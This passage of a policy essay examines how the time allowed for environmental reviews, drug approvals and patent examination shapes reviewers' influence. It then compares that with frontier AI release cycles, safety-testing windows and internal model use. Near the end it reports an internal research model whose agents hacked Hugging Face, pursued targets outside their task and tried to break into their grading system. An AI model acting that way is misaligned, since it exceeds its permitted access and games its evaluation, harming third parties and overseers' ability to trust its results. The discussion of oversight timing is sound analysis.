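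A dispute over roadless areas, the parts of national forests without roads, shows how much that pressure mattered. Courts had repeatedly required the Forest Service to study how development would affect an area's wild character before going ahead. The agency often decided to sell timber there without the study, over its own staff's objections, and hoped nobody would appeal. When somebody did, Ackerman reports, the agency withdrew the sale to avoid almost certain defeat in court. The dissenting employees had been right about the law, but their managers acted only when outsiders challenged the sales.

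### When the agency commits itself first

*Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) concerned an agency that promised to help a tribe hunt whales before it began studying the environmental effects. The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, wanted to resume hunting gray whales under an 1855 treaty and needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal agency responsible for whales, agreed in writing to seek one. It released a draft environmental assessment in August 1997 and the final version in October, about 19 months after the agreement. The agency concluded that the hunt would have no significant effect on the environment.

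A federal appeals court held, by two votes to one, that the agency had done the assessment too late. The majority thought it very likely that the agency's promise, and its efforts on the tribe's behalf, had slanted the assessment. The court ordered the agency to start again under conditions that would allow an objective evaluation. The agency's specialists would have gained little from an extra year in 1997, because their managers had already promised to support the plan they were studying.

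Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, had explained the general problem in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). The Sierra Club wanted a court to halt work on a cargo port and causeway at Sears Island, Maine, while it argued that the project's EIS was inadequate. Judges usually grant such an order only to prevent irreparable harm, and the lower court had refused.

Breyer reasoned that the harm begins when officials decide without proper information, because an uninformed choice puts the environment at greater risk. A court can order a better study later, but by then the agency and private companies may have committed themselves to the plan, which makes the new study less likely to change the agency's decision. Breyer described this as the difficulty of stopping "a bureaucratic steam roller" once it has started. The appeals court told the lower court to reconsider, but did not hold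 that every breach of NEPA justifies halting a project.

Breyer was describing how he thought organisations behave, and he had no data on how often they do so. People with experience of NEPA gave a similar account a few years later. The White House Council on Environmental Quality consulted both supporters and critics for *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), its study of the law's first 25 years. Participants said the process often began too late to be fully effective. The Council found that agencies sometimes consulted others only after they had in effect made the decision. It also found that managers who had learned to use NEPA well could more easily turn down poor proposals and had less paperwork to do later.

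A review can take so long that analysts lose their influence over the decision. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in 2004 that an EIS typically arrives too late to influence the decision because it takes so long to produce. During those years the agency may negotiate with a company, ask Congress for money or promise a local community jobs. Each of these steps makes it harder for a manager to accept bad news from a biologist, even though none is a final decision. The Department of Agriculture prefers to start an EIS only once an internal proposal is final, which adds to the risk because analysts who did not help shape the proposal may start their work after the point when it would have been most useful.

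### How a review can be both long and rushed

The Forest Service spent several years reviewing its rules for the northern spotted owl, a bird of the Pacific Northwest's old forests, but its biologists were still short of time. In June 1984 the agency approved a regional guide that included standards for managing owl habitat. Opponents appealed, and in March 1985 a senior Agriculture Department official ordered a supplementary EIS. The Forest Service signed its new decision in December 1988, but courts soon found fault with it. In 1990 the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the owl as threatened, an outcome the Forest Service had been determined to avoid.

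Managers made one of the most important choices early in the review, when they limited the supplement to the owl instead of studying the future of old forests in general, because the wider question was more controversial. The biologists then had to work out how much habitat the owls needed to survive. According to Ackerman, they had inconsistent data from several sources and too little time for new research, and had to answer questions that the data could not settle. Managers sometimes asked them to describe their data and conclusions differently to change the emphasis.

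The agency knew that its 1984 standards were inadequate, and its policy was to keep open the options under study. But it applied the policy unevenly. The forest changed during the review, and Ackerman had no doubt that options for protecting the owl narrowed. The agency also received 42,000 public comments, mostly form letters, and it was unclear how anyone could make good use of them.

For a biologist in this position, delay can do harm, because slowing down a review protects the environment only if the existing situation is better than the proposal. Holding up a new dam keeps the river flowing as before, but holding up a new policy for a forest where logging is already under way lets the logging continue under the old policy. Ackerman points out that failing to approve a new land management policy is in effect a decision to continue the old one.

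People who want more development can also use delay. The forest plans required by the 1976 law took from five to more than ten years to complete. In California and the Pacific Northwest, Ackerman writes, some of the delay came from political efforts to revise the planning process after it had produced low timber harvest levels. Officials changed the procedure in the hope of getting higher harvest levels, rather than openly criticizing the results.

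Much of the data in the forest plans was out of date by the time the plans were finished. Planners had built the databases in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and some were more than ten years old by then. Each plan would guide a forest for another 10 to 15 years. The agency had put so much work into the analysis over the long planning effort that managers were reluctant to redo it, even when the biologists produced new information. When the new owl standards arrived, the agency made only minimal changes to the plans to "reflect" them.

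Staff turnover can also weaken an analyst's position. Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) describes the Forest Service's policy of moving officers from post to post. In a review that lasts five years or more, a biologist may persuade one ranger to protect a stream and then have to persuade the next. The biologist may also leave, and a successor who never visited the site then has to defend the analysis. It is hard to say how often turnover changes a decision, but the risk grows with the length of the review.

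Long reviews also give staff more time to write with judges in mind, producing what the Council on Environmental Quality in 1997 called "litigation-proof" documents. Fear of lawsuits gives managers a reason to listen to a specialist who finds a serious gap in the analysis. But it also means specialists spend their week on references, appendices and replies to comments, which leaves less time to examine a stream or suggest a better place for a road.

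### Early entry, working time and the power to delay

People who credit or blame "long reviews" may mean any of three things: early entry, when analysts join before managers commit to a plan; working time, the hours and field seasons analysts actually have for study; or the power to delay a project until somebody answers an objection. The official duration of an EIS measures none of these. A review may last six years even though the analysts join after the main decision, spend four months on fieldwork and cannot hold up the project.

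The evidence is strongest for early entry, and includes *Metcalf*, the owl review and the experience of the people the Council consulted in 1997. Most of this evidence comes from failures. It shows that analysts who arrive late are often powerless, but it is weaker evidence that those who arrive early usually succeed. Shapiro's findings are a reason for caution, because the analysts who join earliest may also be the least free to object.

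There is also good evidence that the power to delay gives analysts influence when outsiders can use it. The roadless timber sales are the clearest example, and Biber considers the public's ability to enforce NEPA's procedures in court one of the most important reasons for whatever success the law has had in changing agency culture. But the analysts do not control this power. They cannot file a formal objection as Forest Service employees, and they cannot make an outside group take up their concern. The owl case also shows that delay is of little use when the harm is already happening.

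Working time matters up to a point. An analyst who has not surveyed a site has little to bargain with, and the owl biologists could have used more time for research. But their review had already lasted more than three years, and much of the trouble came from its narrow scope and from pressure to change the emphasis of the findings. Analysts with four years therefore don't necessarily have more influence than analysts with two. A fair test would need similar projects with reviews of different lengths, and even the overall effect of NEPA is hard to isolate. Biber quotes another legal scholar, Michael Herz, who considered a controlled experiment impossible because so many other things influence agencies' decisions.

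Taylor's evidence can't show that multi-year reviews gave analysts their influence. His book appeared in 1984, so the influence he described cannot have come from the reviews that agencies completed in 2010–2017, which took 4.5 years on average from notice to decision. Some earlier reviews were already long, though, and the average in GAO's small sample from 1975 and 1976 was 31 months.

The survey by Stern and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that long reviews were essential. In 2006, nearly 8,000 Forest Service employees worked on nearly 6,000 NEPA reviews. Between 2010 and 2017, the agency completed only about 35 impact statements a year. Unless the mix of reviews had changed greatly, most of the specialists' experience came from assessments and exclusions, which are usually much shorter. The specialists still cared more than line officers about reducing environmental harm.

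The hiring that Taylor and Biber describe took many years, but that time went into building a staff, not into any one review. A biologist the Forest Service hired in 1975 might work on dozens of projects, train younger colleagues and get to know the rangers well enough to hear about a timber sale early. Specialists could keep that kind of influence even with shorter reviews if the agency retained them and still consulted them at the start.

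## What happens when reviewers get less time

Agency specialists might keep much of their influence in shorter reviews if managers still consult them early. US policy has been testing this since 2023. Congress has set deadlines and page limits, the Supreme Court has narrowed what a review must cover, and a law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 weakens the lawsuits that used to back up analysts' objections. Nobody has yet measured how these changes have affected analysts. The best evidence on time pressure comes from other government reviewers, who assess new drugs and patent applications.

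### Deadlines, page limits and emergency reviews

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 gave NEPA its first statutory deadlines. An agency now has two years to complete an EIS and one year for an environmental assessment. It can extend either deadline in consultation with the applicant, but only by as much time as it needs to finish the document. The act also limits an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 if the action is unusually complex. Citations and appendices don't count, so staff can move technical material to the back instead of cutting it.

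The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* explains that a company waiting for a permit can go to court if the agency misses its deadline. An analyst who needed another field season can't go to court to get one. Opponents of the project can sue, but they have to show that the finished analysis was inadequate, not just that it was rushed.

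Since July 2025, companies have also been able to pay for a faster review. According to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard*, if a company pays 125 percent of the review's cost, the agency must finish an EIS in one year or an assessment in 180 days. ENR's *Senate committee advances budget with fast tracked NEPA option* reported that a Senate draft would also have protected these documents from most lawsuits, but Congress left that out of the final law. A one-year review covers only one breeding season, so a biologist who counts few nesting owls that spring can't go back the next year to find out whether the weather caused the low count.

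In April 2025, after President Trump had declared a national energy emergency, the Interior Department went much further, announcing procedures for completing an environmental assessment in about 14 days and an EIS in about 28. The procedures cover oil, gas, coal, uranium and several other resources, but not wind or solar. In May 2025 the department's Bureau of Land Management approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day assessment. Analysts on such a schedule can check existing surveys and the company's data, but they have almost no time to collect their own.

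| Route | Environmental assessment | EIS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline (2023) | 1 year | 2 years |
| Paid option (2025) | 180 days | 1 year |
| Interior's emergency procedures (2025) | about 14 days | about 28 days |

An agency that faces a deadline has a reason to finish surveys and negotiations before it publishes the notice of intent. Including analysts in this early work could help them, because they would see the project before managers had committed to it. But the early work could also leave analysts with a nearly finished design and a few months to describe its effects.

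In June 2026 EPA proposed adding the 2023 limits to its own NEPA procedures. The proposal also covers the paid option and generally confines a review to the project's own effects, according to *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (Guillén, 2026). EPA argued that shorter documents could help decision-makers and the public review them sooner. Guillén gives recent averages of 2.8 years and 661 pages for a final EIS, so the basic page limit is less than a quarter of the average length. Public comment on the proposal closed on 27 July. The December 2026 law requires every agency to revise its procedures again regardless of what EPA does with the proposal.

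### A narrower subject and weaker lawsuits

The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *Seven County* concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board had written an EIS of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found it inadequate, partly because the board had not fully studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil elsewhere.

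The Supreme Court reversed that decision. As the Congressional Research Service explains, an agency does not have to consider the broader effects of separate projects if it determines that they are remote in both time and place. The ruling gives agencies more authority to decide what their reviews cover.

This may help analysts, because a team that can leave out distant refineries has more time to study the railway's route, which it may be able to change. But a specialist who thinks the drilling matters now has to persuade a manager to study it, and can no longer warn with much confidence that a court will require the study.

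Senate bill S. 5653, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), has since become law. Four senators, two from each party, introduced it on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The president signed it two days later under a House number, H.R. 2347, which the White House uses in *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so nobody will be able to study the law's effects for some time.

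The act puts nearly every stage of a review on a deadline. The Federation of American Scientists, which examined the bill after the Senate passed it, describes penalties aimed at officials. Missed deadlines can lead to a reallocation of staff time, and if a delay lasts long enough, the head of a key permitting agency is barred from traveling more than 25 miles from headquarters. The bill excuses delays only for events such as natural disasters, national emergencies and government shutdowns of more than two weeks, not for a shortage of staff or money. The agency must prove such an event by clear and convincing evidence.

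Other provisions affect who can raise a concern and what analysts can use as evidence. In the version the senators introduced, the lead agency's decision about how much review a project needs binds the other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). A wildlife specialist at a partner agency who thinks a project needs a full EIS would therefore have to persuade the lead agency before it decides. A later change confirms that staff may reuse analysis from a different but similar project, according to the *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* by Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees (ENR and EPW). This could save a team months of repeated work, but it could also allow the team to describe one stream with data from another.

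The changes to lawsuits may affect an analyst's bargaining position the most. Opponents now have 150 days to challenge a review, down from up to six years, and only people who commented on the project can sue. Joule Post reports that if a court finds a flaw, it can only send the review back to the agency for correction and can no longer cancel the approval and stop construction.

This changes the calculation for a manager deciding whether to give in to a specialist. In the earlier example, an objection with a 30 percent chance of causing a $1 million delay made it worth spending $200,000 to move a road. If work can now continue while staff correct the study, and losing in court costs only $100,000 in extra analysis, the expected cost of ignoring the objection falls to 0.30 × $100,000 = $30,000. The manager then no longer saves money by moving the road.

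### What the early figures measure

The 2023 law requires agencies to tell Congress which deadlines they missed. In a June 2025 letter that combined their reports, the Council on Environmental Quality (2025) listed 153 late environmental assessments and two late impact statements over the previous two years. The Army Corps of Engineers accounted for 85 of the assessments and the Forest Service for 22.

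The low number of late impact statements does not show that agencies had learned to write them in two years. The count ran from 3 June 2023 to 3 June 2025, so a statement begun under the new law could hardly have missed its two-year deadline by then. Agencies could also extend their deadlines. Reporting to the Council was voluntary, and the Council told agencies that they need not report if they had missed no deadlines. The Interior Department is not on the list, which could mean that it met every deadline or that it sent no report. The letter also does not give the number of reviews that agencies finished on time, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

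Some evidence suggests that the page limits have had an effect. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, the environmental group Clean Air Task Force and the data scientist Kasey Zapatka found a real but modest reduction in the length of energy-related impact statements after the 2023 law. They call the result early, and it is only an association. Agencies had other reasons to write less during those years, including the *Seven County* decision.

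Shorter reviews might lead to more lawsuits. *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays* (Rossetti, 2021) used a study of 1,499 federal cases to compare agencies' review times with how often opponents sued them. The Forest Service, which is relatively fast, was 1.4 times as likely to face a lawsuit as other agencies, while the slow Federal Highway Administration was 0.3 times as likely. Rossetti wants faster reviews and published the analysis through the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He acknowledged that this creates a "catch-22", because if agencies have to write quickly, courts may send more of their work back. He added that the government is more likely to lose cases about the adequacy of an EIS than other NEPA cases.

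The comparison can't show that speed causes lawsuits, because these agencies do very different things. The Forest Service sells timber on public land, where conservation groups follow its plans closely, while many highway projects widen existing roads. In 2005, Congress also gave opponents of highway projects only 180 days to sue, when the usual limit was six years. A better test would follow one agency as its reviews became faster or slower.

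The published counts of deadlines, pages and lawsuits don't measure whether analysts changed a decision. An EIS may be short because the team moved a road early and had little damage left to describe, or because nobody had time to visit the stream. Opponents may not sue because the agency's biologist got the problem fixed, or because they could not afford a lawyer. To measure analysts' influence, researchers would have to compare first proposals with final decisions and trace which changes came from the agency's own staff, for similar projects before and after 2023.

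### Waste, scrutiny and staffing

Reformers argue that much of the work in a long review does nothing for the environment. In a memo, the House Natural Resources Committee (2025) blamed an increasingly complex process for unwieldy documents, excessive timelines and frivolous lawsuits. Bagley's argument that agencies write so much to protect themselves in court supports part of the reformers' case. If he is right, a weaker threat of lawsuits should let specialists spend less time writing some of the references and appendices.

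Delay also reduces the value of projects that eventually go ahead because, as Rossetti points out, a benefit is worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 5 percent, for example, a project worth $100 million on the day it opens is worth about $91 million (100 ÷ 1.05²) if it opens two years late. Some of the delayed projects are good for the environment. Of the 47 active NEPA reviews Rossetti counted at the Department of Energy in 2021, 20 concerned clean energy, transmission or conservation and seven concerned fossil fuels.

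This is one reason BAAJA attracted supporters who usually disagree. Gearino and Lavelle (2026) reported in *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* that advocates of clean energy and of fossil fuels both supported it, while many environmental groups warned of disaster.

David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer, is one of the bill's harshest critics. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, an October memo on the bill as introduced, Bookbinder (2026) accepted that it would make renewable energy easier to permit and greatly improve transmission policy. But he argued that its exclusions, substitutes and strict deadlines would make NEPA review "largely meaningless", and that its new rules for lawsuits would make what remained of it unenforceable. The 150-day limit on filing suit worried him less than the other changes, because people who have followed a review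 can decide within that time whether to sue.

Bookbinder's greatest concern was a part of the bill called "Project Certainty". By his reading, it would make the terms of a project's federal permits permanent, so that no agency could make them more protective even if circumstances changed. The bill would also shorten the time analysts have before approval, which would matter more because problems found afterwards could no longer lead to stricter conditions.

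Other critics, including the Federation of American Scientists, say deadlines miss the main problem, a lack of people. The Clean Air Task Force and Zapatka also recommend hiring more staff and keeping experienced permitting experts. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, partly addresses this with a Permitting Improvement Fund and a section on staffing at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. But the fund only helps if Congress puts money in it, and the deadlines apply whether or not Congress does.

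A simple calculation supports the critics on staffing but weakens the claim that a deadline must reduce scrutiny. Suppose an office has four hydrologists and starts four reviews a year, each lasting four years. It has 16 reviews under way at a time, and each receives one year of a hydrologist's work in total. If reviews take two years, the office has eight under way, and each still receives one year of work. If the office loses two hydrologists, each review receives half a year of work, however long it officially lasts.

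In practice the change would be less smooth. The office would have to clear its existing reviews while starting new ones, and faster permits might attract more applications. Adding people also can't speed up some work, such as observing a river through a dry summer and a spring flood. But for most reviews, the number of specialists per project is a better guide to working time than the deadline. An agency that shortens its reviews may lose little scrutiny if it keeps its specialists, but probably loses a good deal if it also cuts staff.

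### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, to charge those companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency committed to target dates for its decisions.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA's drug approvals bunched in the weeks just before its review deadlines. They compared drugs the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times, and checked which ones later had safety problems.

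In the original article, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline as for other drugs. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. If one in 100 other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about five in 100 of the deadline drugs were. But withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8 times as high.

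FDA officials objected that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the link from the agency's own records. The researchers published a correction in July 2008 but maintained that deadline approvals still had more safety problems. The original odds ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline. One possible reason, suggested by evidence from the agency's advisory committees, is that deadlines can hinder discussion late in a review.

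The FDA did not choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. It may have approved the straightforward ones early and left the difficult ones to the end, and the difficult ones might have caused more trouble however long the reviewers had. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, many of which were presumably difficult too. But it prevents a clean estimate of the deadline's own effect.

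The drug study also complicates the argument about staffing, because it found signs of trouble near the deadline even though the fees had paid for more FDA reviewers. More staff can do more work on each application, but a question that arises in the last week may still take longer than a week to answer.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent examination provides stronger evidence, because the US patent office reduces examiners' time per application in regular steps as they rise in rank, on the assumption that they have become more efficient. An application may wait for years, but an examiner spends only about 19 hours on it on average, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions, and writing and defending a decision.

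In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through promotions, using records of individual applications. Each promotion cut the time for a given type of application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. An examiner at the highest grade in the study had about half as long as one at the lowest.

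After a promotion, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if every examiner had as much time as the most junior ones, the office's grant rate would fall by roughly 14 percentage points, or nearly a fifth. They also found evidence that the additional patents were of below-average quality. Without that evidence, the higher grant rate could have meant that experienced examiners were less likely to reject good inventions by mistake.

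Besides changing the time allowed, promotions bring higher pay and less supervision. Experience could also make an examiner more generous. To address this, Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner before and after promotion and accounted separately for years of experience. This makes time pressure a convincing explanation, though they could not rule out every other effect of promotion. The estimate for the whole office is less certain than the direction of the change, because it assumes that senior examiners would respond to extra hours as junior ones do.

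The rules help explain why examiners with less time approved more patents. An applicant is entitled to a patent unless the office can give a legal reason to refuse it. To refuse one, the examiner has to find an earlier invention and explain why it defeats the claim, which takes more work than granting the patent. If applicants had been required to prove that nothing similar existed, less time might have led to more refusals instead.

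### Reviewers who advise but do not decide

A patent examiner's search leads directly to a decision, but an agency biologist's survey goes to a line officer who may ignore it. The FDA is closer to the second case, because many of the scientists who assess a drug advise a more senior official who signs the approval. The study of drug deadlines measured the agency's final decisions, so it can't show whether rushed scientists missed the dangers or reported them and managers approved the drugs anyway.

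The finding most likely to apply to advisers is that people search less when they have less time. An analyst has to do extra work to support an objection, such as visiting a site or running another test, but can usually accept a proposal without it. Time pressure is therefore likely to reduce the number of well-supported objections, even if the analyst is just as concerned about harm. The size of the effect in the patent office doesn't apply to advisers, because patent examiners face different rules and rewards.

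The effect of cutting an adviser's time also depends on how often the manager acts on the adviser's findings. The chance that an adviser changes a decision is the chance of finding a problem multiplied by the chance that the manager acts on it. Suppose that halving the time lowers the chance of finding a serious problem from 80 to 60 percent. If the manager acts on half of such findings, the adviser's chance of changing the decision falls from 40 to 30 percent. If the manager acts on only one in ten, it falls from 8 to 6 percent, a drop one-fifth as large.

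The chance that an analyst finds a problem is linked to the chance that the manager fixes it. Late findings are usually more expensive to act on, so the manager may be less willing to fix a problem that took most of the review to find. An adviser can report that there was too little time to reach a conclusion, which is harder for an examiner who must decide. But this protects people only if the manager treats an unanswered question as a reason to wait, and a manager who faces penalties for missing a deadline has a strong reason not to.

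## How fast frontier AI models follow one another

Safety evaluators at an AI company usually work towards a launch date rather than a legal deadline. Between February 2025 and early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically each released a new leading model every two to three months. The usual contrast with a multi-year EIS is based on this pace. But companies work on each model for longer than the gap between launches, and their evaluators have a nearly final version for much less time than that gap.

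### Release dates in 2025 and 2026

The table lists each general-purpose model that a company launched as its most capable publicly available model, at least for some kinds of demanding work. It leaves out smaller and cheaper models, revisions, and models that only selected partners could use. The dates come from the companies' announcements, including Anthropic's *Release notes* and Google's changelog for developers.

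| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar) |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | o3 (16 Apr) | Claude Opus 4 (22 May) | none |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | GPT-5 (7 Aug) | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep) | none |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
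| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 (Mar) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 (Apr) | Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 (Jul), GPT-6 Astra (Sep) | Fable 5.1 (1 Sep) | none |
| Oct–early Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov) | Fable 5.2 (Nov) | Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Gemini 4 Carbon (by 11 Nov) |

Some launches have no single date. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reported that the model went first to selected organisations and would reach paying ChatGPT users in the following days. The launch came nearly two months after GPT-5.6 became generally available. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, revised it in May and June, and declared it stable on 17 June, 12 weeks after the public could first use it. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the table uses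 the date when Google added a preview of the model to its platform for businesses, as given in Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*.

The release interval is the time between one company's successive public releases. The next table gives the median interval for leading models alone and for all general-purpose text models, including smaller models and minor updates.

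| Company | Leading models only | With smaller models and minor updates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 9–10 weeks | no more than 7 weeks |
| Anthropic | about 10 weeks | about 5½ weeks |
| Google | about 13 weeks | about 3½ weeks |

Anthropic's second figure adds seven launches, such as Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5. Google's adds 14, mostly versions of its faster Flash models. OpenAI's adds six, including GPT-4.1 and some coding models, and is an upper limit. OpenAI also makes changes too small to count as new models. For example, its *Model Release Notes* describe an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 that improved the style and quality of its answers, with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses.

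The order of the companies therefore depends on which releases are counted. Google has the longest interval of the three when only leading models are counted, but the shortest when all releases are included. Individual intervals also vary widely around the medians. Anthropic launched Fable 5 12 days after Opus 4.8, while Google took 238 days to get from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

A short release interval can help analysts, because a company that leaves a problem for the next model, as Anthropic did with some of Fable 5's conversations about self-harm, will have another chance to fix it within months. But a slow study may not be finished before the model it examines is replaced. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending developers' requests for it to a newer model eight weeks later, on 8 October.

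The interval also determines the workload of outside evaluators who test several companies' models. The three companies launched 15 leading models in 2026, or about one every three weeks. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, needs at least one to two weeks for a standard evaluation of one model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's staff have to set up access to the model, adjust the software that lets it use tools, run about a thousand attempts at tasks, and check whether it cheated. In spring 2026, METR listed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not yet measured.

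### Release interval, development time and testing window

The interval between model releases is a poor comparison for the time an EIS takes. The Forest Service completed 276 statements in the eight years from 2010 to 2017, or one every 10 or 11 days, which is a shorter interval than any of the AI companies had between releases. That interval doesn't measure how long the agency's biologists had for each review, because many reviews were under way at once and they took more than three years on average.

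AI companies also work on several models at once. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Its staff can't have trained and tested Sonnet 5.5 from scratch in the six days after Opus 5.5 launched. If a company spent 40 weeks on each model and started a new one every 10 weeks, it would launch one every 10 weeks and have four in progress at any time.

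A model's development time, from the start of training to release, is the closest match to the duration of an EIS. Both run from an organisation's formal start on a proposal to its decision. Neither includes all the earlier work, such as an agency's site surveys or the small experiments that AI companies run before a large training run.

Companies announce launches but rarely say when training began, so nobody can build a table of development times like the one for releases. The starting point can also be unclear when a company makes a new version by training an existing model further, because development could be counted from the original training or from the later work. Even so, development time must often be longer than the release interval, so comparing the time for an EIS with that interval overstates the contrast. Some of the contrast is probably real, though. The median time from notice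 to final EIS was 26 months for statements finished in 2024, and a model that took a full year to develop would still have taken less than half as long.

The testing window is shorter than either, usually lasting days or weeks, and starts only when testers get a nearly final checkpoint. Its length depends on which checkpoint counts as nearly final. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) distinguishes a clock that starts with the first checkpoint from one that starts with the final checkpoint, or with one similar enough to represent the deployed model. If testers receive an early version 60 days before launch and the final version seven days before, the company could truthfully report 60 days of testing, although only seven were on the final version.

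The closest thing an EIS has to the testing window is the time from the draft to the decision, when analysts and outsiders can examine something close to the finished analysis. This period averaged nearly 1.9 years in 2010–2017, though much of it was spent on comments and revisions. Environmental review therefore does allow more time than AI releases at this late stage, though the difference is smaller for the whole process.

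### Internal use before public release

All three measures end with the public release, but a model can start to have effects earlier, because the AI company's employees can use it for research and programming while colleagues are still deciding whether to sell it. By contrast, a timber sale normally does little damage before the record of decision, because logging can't start until then.

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to confidential data. One chart plots the ability of Anthropic's internal and public models over time, and Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses it to estimate how far the public was behind. The chart dates each internal model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. From late February to late September 2026, the best internal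 model was ahead of the best public one by an average of about 5 points on an index of AI capabilities. The average is 5.4 points if the calculation accounts for the 19 days in June when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5.

Index points don't convert directly into weeks, but some dates show how much earlier employees had access than the public. By late February, most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Mythos Preview, the first model in Fable 5's class. The company gave the preview to selected partners in April and launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, so most employees had a model of this class more than three months before the public did. That is longer than Anthropic's median release interval. Fable 5 was a later model with extra safeguards, so this is not the delay for a single finished product. But the chart may understate the lead, because a small research team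 could have started using a model before most staff had access.

The internal models also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace, but that the public and internal models together are not. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning.

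If METR is right, a new model starts to speed up the arrival of the next one as soon as it is used internally, so a review just before the public launch comes too late to prevent this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the same process in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

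Internal use of a model can also cause harm outside the company. In summer 2026, one of OpenAI's internal research models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Thurrott reported. According to Amodei, the attack involved a swarm of AI agents that went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. If OpenAI had scheduled a safety review for a public launch, the review would have come after the attack.

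Safeguards may also be weaker inside a company than in its products. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, believe companies have in many cases not deployed internal safeguards. The researchers did not say how often this happens or at which companies. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice brief, argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

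Some models may never be launched publicly. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) excerpts a November 2026 Axios report that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. If a company keeps such a model for its own work, a review it schedules around the launch never takes place, however much time the policy allows.

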